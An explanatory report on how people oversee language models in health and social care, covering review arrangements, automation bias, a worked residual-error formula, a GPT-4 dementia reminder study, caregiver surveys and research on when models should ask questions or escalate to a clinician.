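# Human oversight of language models in health and care: clarification prompts, escalation and manual correction

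## How a person can oversee a language model in care

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It produces letters, summaries and answers by repeating that step. The text is fluent whether or not it is true, so hospitals and care services usually make a person responsible for catching mistakes.

Language models in health and social care now draft care plans and replies to patients, summarise long medical records, flag possible errors in a clinician's decisions, and interview patients about their symptoms. One common product, the ambient scribe, records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Much of the use is for paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of US doctors used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans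 or progress notes, 28% to summarise charts, 19% to draft replies to patients, and 17% to help with diagnosis.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce a risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe, so a signature alone counts for little. The person overseeing the system may be a clinician (a trained health professional) or another caregiver, meaning anyone who gives care, paid or unpaid, including relatives.

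An arrangement in which a person must or can act on the model's output, before or after it takes effect, is usually called "human in the loop". Some writers use the phrase more narrowly. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) use it only when staff review an output before anyone uses it, and call later checking "human on the loop".

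### Four arrangements

Under review before release, a person must approve or edit each output before it reaches the patient or the record. For example, a nurse may open a drafted reply to a question about a rash, change a sentence and send it. This is a manual correction, which means that a person changes or rejects a model's output. Such corrections are a routine part of this kind of review, and the only consequence of an error the nurse notices is the time spent fixing it. If the system lacks a fact it needs, such as which cream the patient is already using, it can show a clarification prompt, a question to the patient, a caregiver or a clinician, before it writes the draft.

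In review after release, the output goes out at once and a person checks it later. For example, a chatbot might answer a new mother's question at midnight, and a midwife would read the exchange the next morning. Any clarification prompt has to go to the mother, since no staff are present. Manual correction is harder because the midwife must send a second message, and the mother may already have acted on the first. For this reason, Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether staff overseeing such systems find errors in time to correct them.

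Escalation by the model means that the software handles routine cases and passes the others to a person. For example, an automated telephone service calls patients after surgery and transfers the call to a nurse if the patient reports a fever. The nurse may in turn escalate the case to a surgeon. A clarification prompt belongs just before the transfer to the nurse, since one more answer may settle whether the patient needs one. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats deciding, asking for a missing fact and deferring to a clinician as separate actions. Manual correction is possible only on the calls that the nurse receives.

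The transfer to a person depends on trigger rules that designers have to build in. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) gives examples of triggers for health messages, such as generated instructions that contradict the patient's medication data on dose or timing, or the absence of a known safety warning. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as a flawed assumption the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person by default. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue if it has no explicit mechanism for handing over.

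With safety-net alerts, a clinician does the work and the model checks it for mistakes. For example, when a doctor prescribes for a child, the model may warn that the dose is too high. A clarification prompt might ask the doctor for the child's weight. If the warning is wrong, the doctor makes a manual correction by dismissing it; if it is right, the doctor changes the prescription. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* recommends this division of labour for cancer guidelines, with experts writing the recommendations and models auditing them.

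A service can combine these arrangements and need not progress from one to the next. Poursoltan and colleagues note that review before release may permanently remain the right choice for many uses. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) doubt that such review can do all that is expected of it, though they report that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it.

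### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong instruction, or overlooking a problem because the machine failed to detect it. In the formal definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, the first is a commission error and the second an omission error. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in software that advises clinicians, as *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies both errors to therapy, where a psychologist may follow bad advice despite contrary clinical information, or fail to act because no prompt appeared.

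Language models may make the problem worse because they can sound more confident than the content warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person ignores the machine's advice when it is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis, with possibly fatal results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) attributes automation bias to a belief that the system is superior, and under-reliance to confidence in one's own ability or a settled view that the machine's advice is inferior.

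Whether over-reliance or excessive caution does more harm depends on the task. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is usually more serious in health work, because a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while caution is generally safe. This argument is convincing for a drafted letter, where rejecting good text wastes a few minutes, but much less so for a safety-net alert, where a doctor who ignores a correct warning leaves a patient in danger.

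A hospital cannot prevent both missed errors and false alarms simply by telling its staff to avoid them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain why with signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. A reviewer gathers hints that something is wrong and intervenes once the hints seem strong enough. The result depends on two separate factors, sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports an error on a given amount of evidence.

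If a manager warns the nurses that the drafting software is unreliable, they will act on weaker signs of error, catching more of the wrong drafts but also rewriting more of the right ones. Praise for the software has the reverse effect. Both change how readily the nurses intervene, but not how well they tell good drafts from bad. People also intervene less readily when disagreeing with the software brings extra work or risk. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a clinician who judges a thyroid nodule harmless after an AI tool has marked it as suspicious. To override the tool, the clinician must write a justification and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool proves right.

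Reviewers need greater sensitivity to reduce both failures together. Gaube and colleagues break this down into whether the reviewer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. For example, a nurse can check a draft better with the patient's medication list beside it. Reviewers also need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical means of intervening, according to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Without these, review tends to become what *LAAF* (2026) calls ceremonial review, a formal sign-off by someone who has not questioned the evidence.

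### Omissions and alert fatigue

Even a careful reader can miss an omission, which is a fact that belongs in the output but is missing from it. This differs from Mosier's "omission error", which is a lapse by the reviewer. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a paper on the instructions patients take home from hospital, counts missing information as an omission if it was in the reference text and the patient needs it for safe and effective care. It contrasts omission with hallucination, where the model adds clinical information that the reference text does not support.

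A surgeon may notice an invented operation in a note, but a note that omits a penicillin allergy still reads perfectly well. *For the record* points out that the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. This requires checking the note against the recording or the clinician's own memory of the visit. Memory is a weak source when the clinician checks notes at the end of a day of similar consultations, a problem that *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) raises about ambient scribes. The paper adds that subtle shifts of meaning can be just as hard to spot, such as when a tentative suggestion becomes a definite plan.

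Safety-net alerts can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings when there are too many of them. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety programme, attributes it to the number of alerts and the clinical unimportance of most of them. Clinicians rightly dismiss trivial warnings, but the habit carries over to the rare warning that matters. The primer's remedies include removing inconsequential alerts, grading the rest by severity and interrupting the clinician only for the severe ones. However, a system that warns less often may fail to warn of a real danger.

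### Residual error

How much a reviewer helps depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The residual error, the share still wrong after human review, is then:

**residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)s**

The first term counts the mistakes the reviewer misses, and the second counts those the reviewer introduces. In a hypothetical clinic, a model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 5% are wrong. The staff correct 60% of the wrong drafts and introduce mistakes into 1% of the right ones.

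| Before review | Drafts | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Right | 9,500 | 9,405 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,705 | 295 |

After review, 200 + 95 = 295 drafts were wrong, or 2.95%. The staff caught 60% of the errors, but the number of wrong drafts fell by only 41% because they also spoiled 1% of the right drafts, which were far more common than wrong ones.

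The formula also quantifies the trade-off between the two failures. If staff become more suspicious, so that *d* rises to 80% and *s* to 3%, they leave 100 + 285 = 385 wrong drafts, more than before. If they instead become better at telling good drafts from bad, so that *d* rises to 80% while *s* stays at 1%, they leave 195.

Review lowers the error rate only while *s* is smaller than *ed*/(1 − *e*), which is about 3.2% in this clinic. That limit shrinks as models improve. If the original staff reviewed 10,000 drafts from a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, they would miss 40 of the 100 bad drafts and spoil 99 good ones. The clinic would end up with 139 wrong drafts, compared with 100 without review.

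These error counts don't measure harm. One missed overdose is worse than many clumsy edits, so a clinic might reasonably accept more errors overall if fewer of them were dangerous misses.

The formula needs small adjustments for the other arrangements. Under escalation, a person can correct only what the model passes on, so if it escalates half of its wrong outputs and the nurse corrects 60% of those, *d* for the whole service is 30%. Under review after release, the formula describes the record after the check, but patients have already received errors at the full rate *e*. For safety-net alerts, the clinician's decisions replace the drafts, so *d* is the share of wrong decisions that the clinician corrects after a warning, and *s* is the share of right decisions that the clinician changes for the worse because of a false warning.

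Most studies that count errors measure *e*, fewer measure *d*, and almost none measure *s*. Evaluations of ambient scribes in daily use often measure none of the three. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) observe in *From authoring to editing* that these evaluations concentrate on documentation time and the burden on clinicians. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* also finds little work that compares real drafts with the notes clinicians signed.

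Even that comparison does not give *d*. A note may be lightly edited because the draft was good or because the reviewer was careless, as Poursoltan and colleagues warn, and heavy editing may have made a note worse. To separate these cases, someone other than the reviewer has to establish what the correct text was, then judge both the draft and the signed version against it.

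## A dementia reminder system that asks whether a task was done

A reminder app for people with dementia typically shows a message on a tablet, such as "Eat lunch", and waits for someone to press a button. Pressing the button does not mean the person has eaten. They may forget to eat a moment later, or believe they have already eaten. Relatives therefore still phone, visit and check the fridge, although the app should have spared them much of that work.

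Lai, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Dementia Care*, proposed using a language model for some of this checking. In their design, OpenAI's GPT-4 asks a follow-up question after a reminder and alerts a family caregiver if the answer is worrying. The University of Toronto team tested the idea in a simulation with old reminders and invented answers, so no person with dementia used it. Lai, Beaton and colleagues (2025), in *From Checking to Sensemaking*, rebuilt the study around interviews with caregivers. Two members of the team later reported on a related reminder system in two homes.

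### From reminder to alert

The caregiver is first interviewed about the person's routines, household and relationships. GPT-4 needs this context because families write terse reminders. For the test reminder "Home and Garden show", GPT-4 generated a question about whether the person had checked the show's schedule when it had no context, but about whether they were watching the show on television when context was provided. Another context note identified Sam as the household dog.

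The tablet then shows the reminder. GPT-4 receives the reminder's text, the type of task, its priority, the caregiver's notes and a few sample questions, and writes one follow-up question as a clarification prompt. The caregiver reviews the question and approves or rewrites it before the person sees it.

GPT-4 rates the person's answer as high, medium or low concern, using a decision tree based on how critical the task is and how clear the answer is. A vague reply about the stove should therefore rate as more concerning than one about watering the plants. A high rating means the caregiver should step in.

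If the caregiver rewrote the question, the system adds the new wording to the examples it gives GPT-4 next time. This technique, called few-shot prompting, leaves the model unchanged and relies on it to imitate the examples in its prompt. A caregiver can therefore improve later questions without any technical skill, though a clumsy example would affect them just as easily.

The caregiver approves the questions but not GPT-4's ratings of the answers. If GPT-4 wrongly rates an answer as low concern, a caregiver who relies on the alerts has no reason to look at it, so the design protects better against badly worded questions than against missed dangers.

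### Questions that do not rely on memory

The team wanted questions such as "Is the stove knob in the off position?" instead of "Did you turn off the stove?" The second question requires the person to recall an action, which is an ability that dementia damages. It is also easy to answer yes to, and one caregiver told the researchers, "They'll always say yes."

The person can answer the first question by looking at the stove, and that answer is the one that matters for safety. If a visiting daughter turned the stove off, the correct answer to the memory question is no, even though the kitchen is safe.

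Wording also affects dignity. In *Listening before Asking*, Lai, Beaton and colleagues (2026) describe advice from two experienced family caregivers who met the team monthly for over a year. They warned that checking easily turns into a memory test, for example when someone asks what colour a pill was. Such questions can cause anxiety or prompt a reassuring but untrue answer. Caregivers also found that prompts worked better earlier in the day, because confusion often worsens in the late afternoon and evening, a pattern known as sundowning.

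A wet toothbrush doesn't prove that someone brushed their teeth, and a person asked to check it may answer without looking. Some caregivers preferred a plain yes/no question such as "Did you finish your breakfast?", because the listener might forget the start of a longer sentence. Others liked to ask whether the person had used hot or cold water to wet the toothbrush. This is gentler than asking whether they brushed their teeth, but it still relies on memory and assumes that they did, so a person could answer "cold" without having touched the toothbrush.

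GPT-4 did not reliably produce observation-based questions, even with the caregiver's notes. *From Checking to Sensemaking* includes several pairs of questions written without and with this context. For a reminder about brunch, GPT-4 first asked whether the person had set the table, and with context asked whether they had enjoyed the meal. The second question is warmer, but it assumes the person ate, which the system should verify. For a reminder about a visitor due the next day, GPT-4 replaced a question about putting out fresh towels with one about whether the person was excited, which would not show whether anyone had prepared for the visit.

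### What the simulation measured

The researchers took 64 reminders from two earlier studies of reminder systems in people's homes, covering meals, hygiene, appointments, social activities and safety checks. GPT-4 wrote one question per reminder with context and one without, or 128 in all. For each question it also wrote three possible answers, intended to represent low, medium and high concern, and then rated them. This produced 192 answers with context and 192 without, each divided into sets of 81 and 111. The first version of *From Checking to Sensemaking*, from August 2025, gives the number that GPT-4 rated correctly:

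| Condition | First set | Second set | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context | 80 of 81 | 109 of 111 | 189 of 192 (98.4%) |
| Without context | 79 of 81 | 108 of 111 | 187 of 192 (97.4%) |

Three answers were wrong with context, compared with five without it. The rewritten paper still credits context with improving the ratings, but chance could easily produce a difference this small, and the team ran no significance tests.

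The high percentages are also weak evidence of how the system would perform in a home. GPT-4 wrote each answer to express a certain level of concern and then had to identify that level, so the test largely measured whether the model was consistent with itself. People with dementia may give contradictory, irrelevant or false answers. If someone has left the stove on and replies that it is off, a model that interprets the reply correctly will rate it as low concern. A newer model might handle rambling answers better, but it could not tell from the words alone that the person had never looked at the stove.

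The mix of answers was artificial too. One in three represented high concern, but most reminders in daily life probably pass without trouble. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers signal a real problem, and that the model correctly rates 98% of both the troubling and the harmless answers. It would raise about 20 justified alerts and about 20 false ones. When half of the alerts are false, caregivers can develop alert fatigue.

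Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors occurred. Lai and colleagues wrote in the August version that GPT-4 always flagged high-risk tasks correctly, but their table of errors includes a call to a radiology department that GPT-4 rated as medium concern when the correct rating was high. The counts above imply eight errors, but the table lists six.

The researchers acknowledged that the model could not handle ambiguous answers such as "I don't remember". This is a serious weakness because people with memory loss commonly give such answers, and the system must then either ask again or call the caregiver.

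The first author, who had also built the prototype, scored the quality of the questions on a 12-item checklist that included clarity, tone and reliance on memory. The two advisers spot-checked about a tenth of the examples. Context and caregiver feedback made the questions clearer, more specific and more relevant. The abstract of *Generative AI for Dementia Care* describes these gains as significant, again without a statistical test. The researchers had simulated the feedback, so the result suggests that GPT-4 can imitate better examples but does not show that busy relatives would write them.

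The team left out medication reminders because automating health decisions raises ethical problems. Yet the caregivers it interviewed ranked medication first among the tasks they wanted to verify, followed by meals. The simulation therefore provides no evidence on the use that mattered most to them.

### What caregivers wanted to control

By November 2025 the researchers had rewritten the paper to present the simulation as material for discussion, and they said they had not intended it to evaluate technical accuracy. They showed sample questions and ratings to ten family caregivers and one person with early-stage dementia, then asked them which ones they found useful, intrusive or trustworthy.

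The caregivers already had their own ways of checking whether a task was done, such as looking for a damp towel or feeling whether the microwave was still warm. One had heard that a relative had bathed two days in a row, but came home to find no towels to wash. Written records did not always help, and one caregiver had caught a paid worker copying the same notes from one visit to the next.

The caregivers were willing to let a model draft questions, point out unusual events and prepare summaries for the doctor, but not make the final decisions. They asked to edit its wording, see why it had raised an alert, and set how readily it did so. One cared about medication, the stove and whether a relative left the house, but not whether she watered the plants. Another expected the right alert threshold to change over time.

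Lai and colleagues turned these wishes into a four-stage framework. The software detects something unusual, combines several kinds of evidence, summarises them, and keeps a shared record of who changed what. The caregiver can adjust the system throughout. The researchers had not yet validated the framework in a working system.

Greater control also means more work, because someone has to approve the questions, adjust the thresholds and correct the summaries. In the August version, the researchers asked whether the system would relieve caregivers or turn them into its supervisors. The caregivers also expected to bear the consequences if the system made a mistake. The March 2025 abstract had suggested that the system could reduce caregiver stress. According to *Listening before Asking*, the advisers later steered the team away from claiming that its work would reduce caregivers' workload.

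### Two homes with a reminder system

In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) placed tablets in two homes, where the person with dementia could respond to a reminder by pressing Done, Do Later or Not Done. Caregivers used a phone app to set reminders, attach optional follow-up questions, and receive alerts and reports. The study provides some evidence of how relatives use the information such a system collects. It examined only the reminders, logs, alerts and reports, so it did not test GPT-4's questions or ratings.

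In the first home, shared by several generations, a woman cared for her grandfather. Over four weeks the system delivered 144 reminders, about five a day, and the household acknowledged 120 of them (83%). In the second, an apartment, a woman cared for her husband with help from her brother, who lived elsewhere. Over eight weeks the system delivered 979 reminders, about 17 a day, and the household acknowledged 252 (26%).

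The second man did not necessarily complete far fewer tasks, despite these figures. His wife had often scheduled reminders around an ideal day, and he sometimes did the task after the reminder had disappeared from the screen. The couple also went out to appointments and could not predict when they would get home. At least one bedroom tablet stopped working, and the daylight saving clock change disrupted the schedule. The man in the first home had large fingers and found it hard to press the buttons accurately. He also sometimes marked a reminder as done without doing the task, the same problem that had prompted the GPT-4 design.

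The families used the data differently. The granddaughter looked at notifications while at work, mainly for reassurance that the man was up and active. Other people in the house heard the reminders and acted on them, so the log reflected the whole household's behaviour. The wife treated the reminders as prompts to check on her husband. "It's a reminder for me, not for him," she said. She sometimes corrected the log when it showed a task as missed but she had seen him finish it. Her brother used the alerts to decide when to follow up from a distance.

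She rarely had time for the reports because she was managing her own illness as well as his care. The weekly percentages were also hard to interpret, since a drop might mean only that the couple had been out more. Caregivers suggested comparing longer periods and adding a simple way to mark absences.

Manual correction in the second home thus depended on the wife, who saw what happened but had little time. Her brother could read the alerts but could not see whether the tablet was right. GPT-4's follow-up questions might give a distant relative more information, but with 17 reminders a day, approving a new question for each would be a considerable burden. Families could reduce it by reusing questions they had already approved.

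More questions could also distress the person with dementia. The husband became confused and frustrated when the tablet asked about something he believed he had already done, and felt that it was contradicting him. An observation-based question might avoid some of these arguments, but neither study tested this. Simply adding the man's name to the spoken message helped in the first home, where he began to recognise that the reminders were for him.

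Two households are too few to show whether such systems save work. The granddaughter felt the reminders relieved her of having to remember everything. The wife felt some of the same relief, but she also followed up missed prompts and corrected the log, which is close to the supervisory role the researchers had worried about.

### Whether family caregivers check AI advice

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often family caregivers check AI advice, or how many errors they catch. To measure this, researchers would need to give caregivers advice containing known mistakes and record which ones they noticed. Existing surveys show who uses chatbots, and some include what people report about their own habits.

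*Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving* (Monin, Angrisani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on use. The researchers surveyed 1,300 unpaid US caregivers between August and October 2025. Of the 487 who had used a chatbot, 121 (25%) had used one for caregiving. Chatbot users with lower internet literacy, lower scores on cognitive tests and more uncertainty about how to provide care were more likely to have used one for this purpose. The researchers suggest that some of these caregivers may be less able to recognise a chatbot's limitations, although the data cannot establish this. They did not ask whether caregivers verified the answers.

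Nine in ten people who use AI for health information say they take steps to verify it, according to TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources*, which reports on a survey for the medical publisher Merck Manuals. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) puts the sample at 2,057 US adults, including 1,285 users. Parents of children under 18 were more likely than other adults to use AI this way (83% compared with 52%). The nine-in-ten figure is reassuring, but it covers users in general rather than parents specifically. It is also self-reported, and may include people who only glanced at a second website.

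*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on 115 respondents, of whom 74 were parents or guardians of a child with a rare disease and the others were patients. Several parents described asking a chatbot for its sources, reading them, and comparing the answers of two or more AI tools. The researchers caution that people can end up checking AI against other AI tools or online material without consulting a clinician.

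In the same survey, 78% had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. That figure overstates the problem because 52 of the 115 respondents had never used AI for the disease. Twenty-three respondents reported such a discussion, which is 37% of the 63 who had used AI if all 23 were users.

People can check a chatbot's answer and still miss an error. One parent noticed that a chatbot had given the wrong number of exons, the segments that make up a gene's final message, for the gene MED13L. Few parents would know enough genetics to spot this. Three quarters of the respondents had a university degree, so families in general may also check less carefully than this sample did.

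Interviews show what caregivers want more than how they behave. In *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, two caregivers of people with dementia wanted a human professional to confirm the AI's judgement of their relative's condition. *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025) found that Alzheimer's caregivers had some trust in a chatbot, but they had formed it in low-stakes sessions guided by researchers. They might be more cautious with a chatbot, or depend on it more, when alone with a sick parent at night.

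Other studies have evaluated the advice itself. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from an online forum for Alzheimer's caregivers. The language models' answers were more polite than those of other caregivers and about as informative as those of physicians, so readers could not easily judge their reliability by tone. *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check answers to more than 20,000 caregiver posts for risks such as false information and unwarranted certainty. When the models revised their answers in response, the risks fell by 45% to 98%. Researchers and clinicians helped validate this method, but the study did not test whether caregivers could spot the same problems.

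## When a model should ask a question and when it should pass the case to a person

The dementia reminder system from Toronto had no good way to handle the answer "I don't remember". Software that receives this reply can assume that the person did the task, ask another question, or escalate by calling the family caregiver. Assuming the person did the task may leave a danger undetected, while asking or escalating takes up someone's time and patience. A designer can weigh all three options in a single decision.

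### The option with the lowest expected cost

The expected cost of an option is what it would cost on average over many similar cases. Let *p* be the chance that the model's judgement is wrong, and *H* the harm if it is. One more question has a burden *b* and leaves a smaller chance of error, *q*. Escalation costs *s* in staff or caregiver time. The expected costs are then:

**judge = pH**

**ask = b + qH**

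**escalate = s**

The system should choose the option with the lowest expected burden. Suppose a person doesn't remember whether they did a task, and there is a 0.3 chance that they did not. Asking one more question adds a burden of 1 and cuts the chance of error to 0.05, while calling the caregiver adds a burden of 5 and settles whether the task was done. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

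| Task | Harm | Judge | Ask | Escalate | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering the plants | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5 | Judge |
| Eating lunch | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | Ask |
| Turning off the stove | 100 | 30 | 6 | 5 | Escalate |

The model is equally uncertain about all three tasks, so a single confidence threshold would treat them alike. With these figures, judging has the lowest expected loss for harms below 4, asking for harms between 4 and 80, and escalating for harms above 80.

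A question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to reduce the risk. Asking is better than judging when *H* is greater than *b*/(*p* − *q*). If the answer would probably be another "I don't remember", the chance of error might fall only to 0.2. Asking about lunch would then have an expected loss of 3, the same as judging, and asking would be the best option only for harms between 10 and 20.

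The rule assumes that the caregiver always gets the right answer. If a caregiver who was away from home were wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from escalating the stove question would be 5 + 2 = 7, more than from asking. The rule also treats harm as fixed, although a pan on a lit burner becomes more dangerous with each further question. The main practical difficulty is that the system has to estimate *p* and *q*, which it can do only if it detects that information is missing.

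### Whether models notice that a fact is missing

Early models rarely asked for missing facts. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, turned two sets of multiple-choice medical questions into simulated consultations. The model acting as the doctor received only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It could then question a second program, which answered from the full patient record. Without an explicit option to ask, the models always answered at once. With the option, they still asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered immediately from the same facts. GPT-3.5's results on the larger set of questions show the pattern:

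| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full record | 55.8% |
| The brief description, with no option to ask | 45.6% |
| The brief description, with an option to ask | 42.2% |
| The brief description, with a confidence check before each question | 50.2% |

Much of the loss came from the way GPT-3.5 handled the conversation. It repeated questions and asked for facts that the record did not contain. When the researchers removed the repetitions and rewrote the exchange as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. In the most accurate version, the model wrote out its reasoning and rated its confidence from 1 to 5 three times, then asked a question if the average rating was too low. Writing out the reasoning mainly improved the questions, because it identified the missing fact. Even this version closed only about half of the accuracy gap between the brief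 description and the full record.

Those models are now several generations old, but missing facts still lower accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.58 with limited information and 0.86 with full information on questions from the same exam. On 61% of the questions, the model chose the right option in at least two of four attempts without the missing facts. This is a weakness in tests of this kind, because a model can pick the correct diagnosis from a list without learning what a doctor would need to know.

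HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with scoring criteria written by physicians. One of its seven themes, context-seeking, tests whether a model detects that important details are missing and asks for them. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

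In one example, a user describes a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen level is falling. The reply earned points for not seeking unnecessary context but none for urging emergency care, because it did not do so early and clearly. These criteria are consistent with the rule that a model should not keep asking questions while a patient deteriorates.

Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, which sells a medical assistant, and their account of the test is more informative than their results. On 1,000 difficult conversations, Synduct's product scored 0.62 for context awareness. They estimated from a published chart that xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.16. Context awareness also covers more than asking questions, including adapting to the user's role and region.

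*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a short prompt that tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions and check the request for mistaken premises. All four models given this prompt scored higher on HealthBench Professional, even after adjusting for reply length. The option to ask lowered accuracy in *MediQ*, but the two tests measure different things. HealthBench marks a single reply and can reward a good question for its own sake, whereas Li and colleagues measured the diagnosis the model reached after hearing the answers.

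Other researchers have studied how to choose the most useful question. *MedClarify* (2026) found that missing key information raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points, even in leading models, and proposes follow-up questions that distinguish between the possible diagnoses. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses a similar method with a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts. The software finds the unknown fact that best separates the possible explanations, asks about it, and discards the explanations that the answer rules out. It stops when it can find no further informative question in the graph, which limits the burden on the patient.

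### Three current models given all three options

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* tested how Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra chose between making a diagnosis, asking for more information and deferring to a clinician. The researchers created 200 situations by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the records of 50 synthetic patients. They did not tell the models how much remained hidden. A model that chose to ask could pick one hidden fact from a list, and then had to diagnose or defer.

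At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Given the complete record, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more information in half of them, although there was none left to give. The comparison suggests that switching models could greatly change how many cases reach a hospital's staff, but it does not show which model is best, because GPT ran with its reasoning switched off.

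Asking led Qwen to diagnose more often, but not clearly more accurately. It made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after learning a fact it had chosen, compared with 57% after learning a random fact from the same list, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Its diagnoses were right about equally often, 65% of the time with the chosen fact and 67% with the random one. In terms of the cost rule, Qwen acted as though the question had reduced its chance of error, when it may not have.

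When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With all three options, it made only 78 correct diagnoses but still made 30 wrong ones. Part of the drop in correct diagnoses probably came from the 25 complete records on which Qwen asked for facts that did not exist and so never reached a decision. A deployed system would need a rule for such cases, such as escalating when nobody can answer the question. The data included the correct diagnoses but not when Qwen should have asked or deferred, so the study could not assess the timing of either action.

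### What people leave out

A simulated patient answers from a complete record, but real people may not know which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home.

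When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. Using a model did not significantly improve participants' choice of care.

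The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned further symptoms later. Better questions might have helped in the remaining nine. But clarification prompts could solve only part of the problem, because the largest drop came after a model had named a relevant condition, when participants left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct, so users had to pick out the right one.

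The participants were acting out a script, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. The findings on simulated patients are likely to hold for newer models too. When simulated patients replaced the participants, they named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Good results with simulated patients, as in *MediQ*, are therefore weak evidence that a model's questions will work with real ones.

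In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested clarifying questions on 130 US adults with their own health concerns. Each participant used both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version that the Google team had trained to ask for context, in random order. In the conversations that participants shared, the ordinary model asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies, while the trained version asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7%. Participants found the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The researchers did not measure whether its answers were more accurate.

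Where a question appears on the screen can affect whether people answer it. In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the model's questions, because long replies hid them or made them seem rhetorical. The researchers later moved the model's answer into a separate column so that the questions stood alone. The final comparison changed both the layout and the model, so it cannot separate their effects.

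People may also mind questions less than designers expect. In the first round, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. But they had all volunteered for an hour-long session, and a tired caregiver might be less patient.

### How a model estimates its own uncertainty

Deciding when to escalate a case requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence, either as a number such as 0.6 or on a scale from "very confident" to "very unconfident". This works with any model, but the stated confidence is generated text like the rest of the answer and can also be wrong.

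Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If seven of ten runs produce the same diagnosis, the confidence in that diagnosis is 0.7. Li and colleagues similarly repeated the confidence rating and found that this helped only when the model also wrote out its reasoning.

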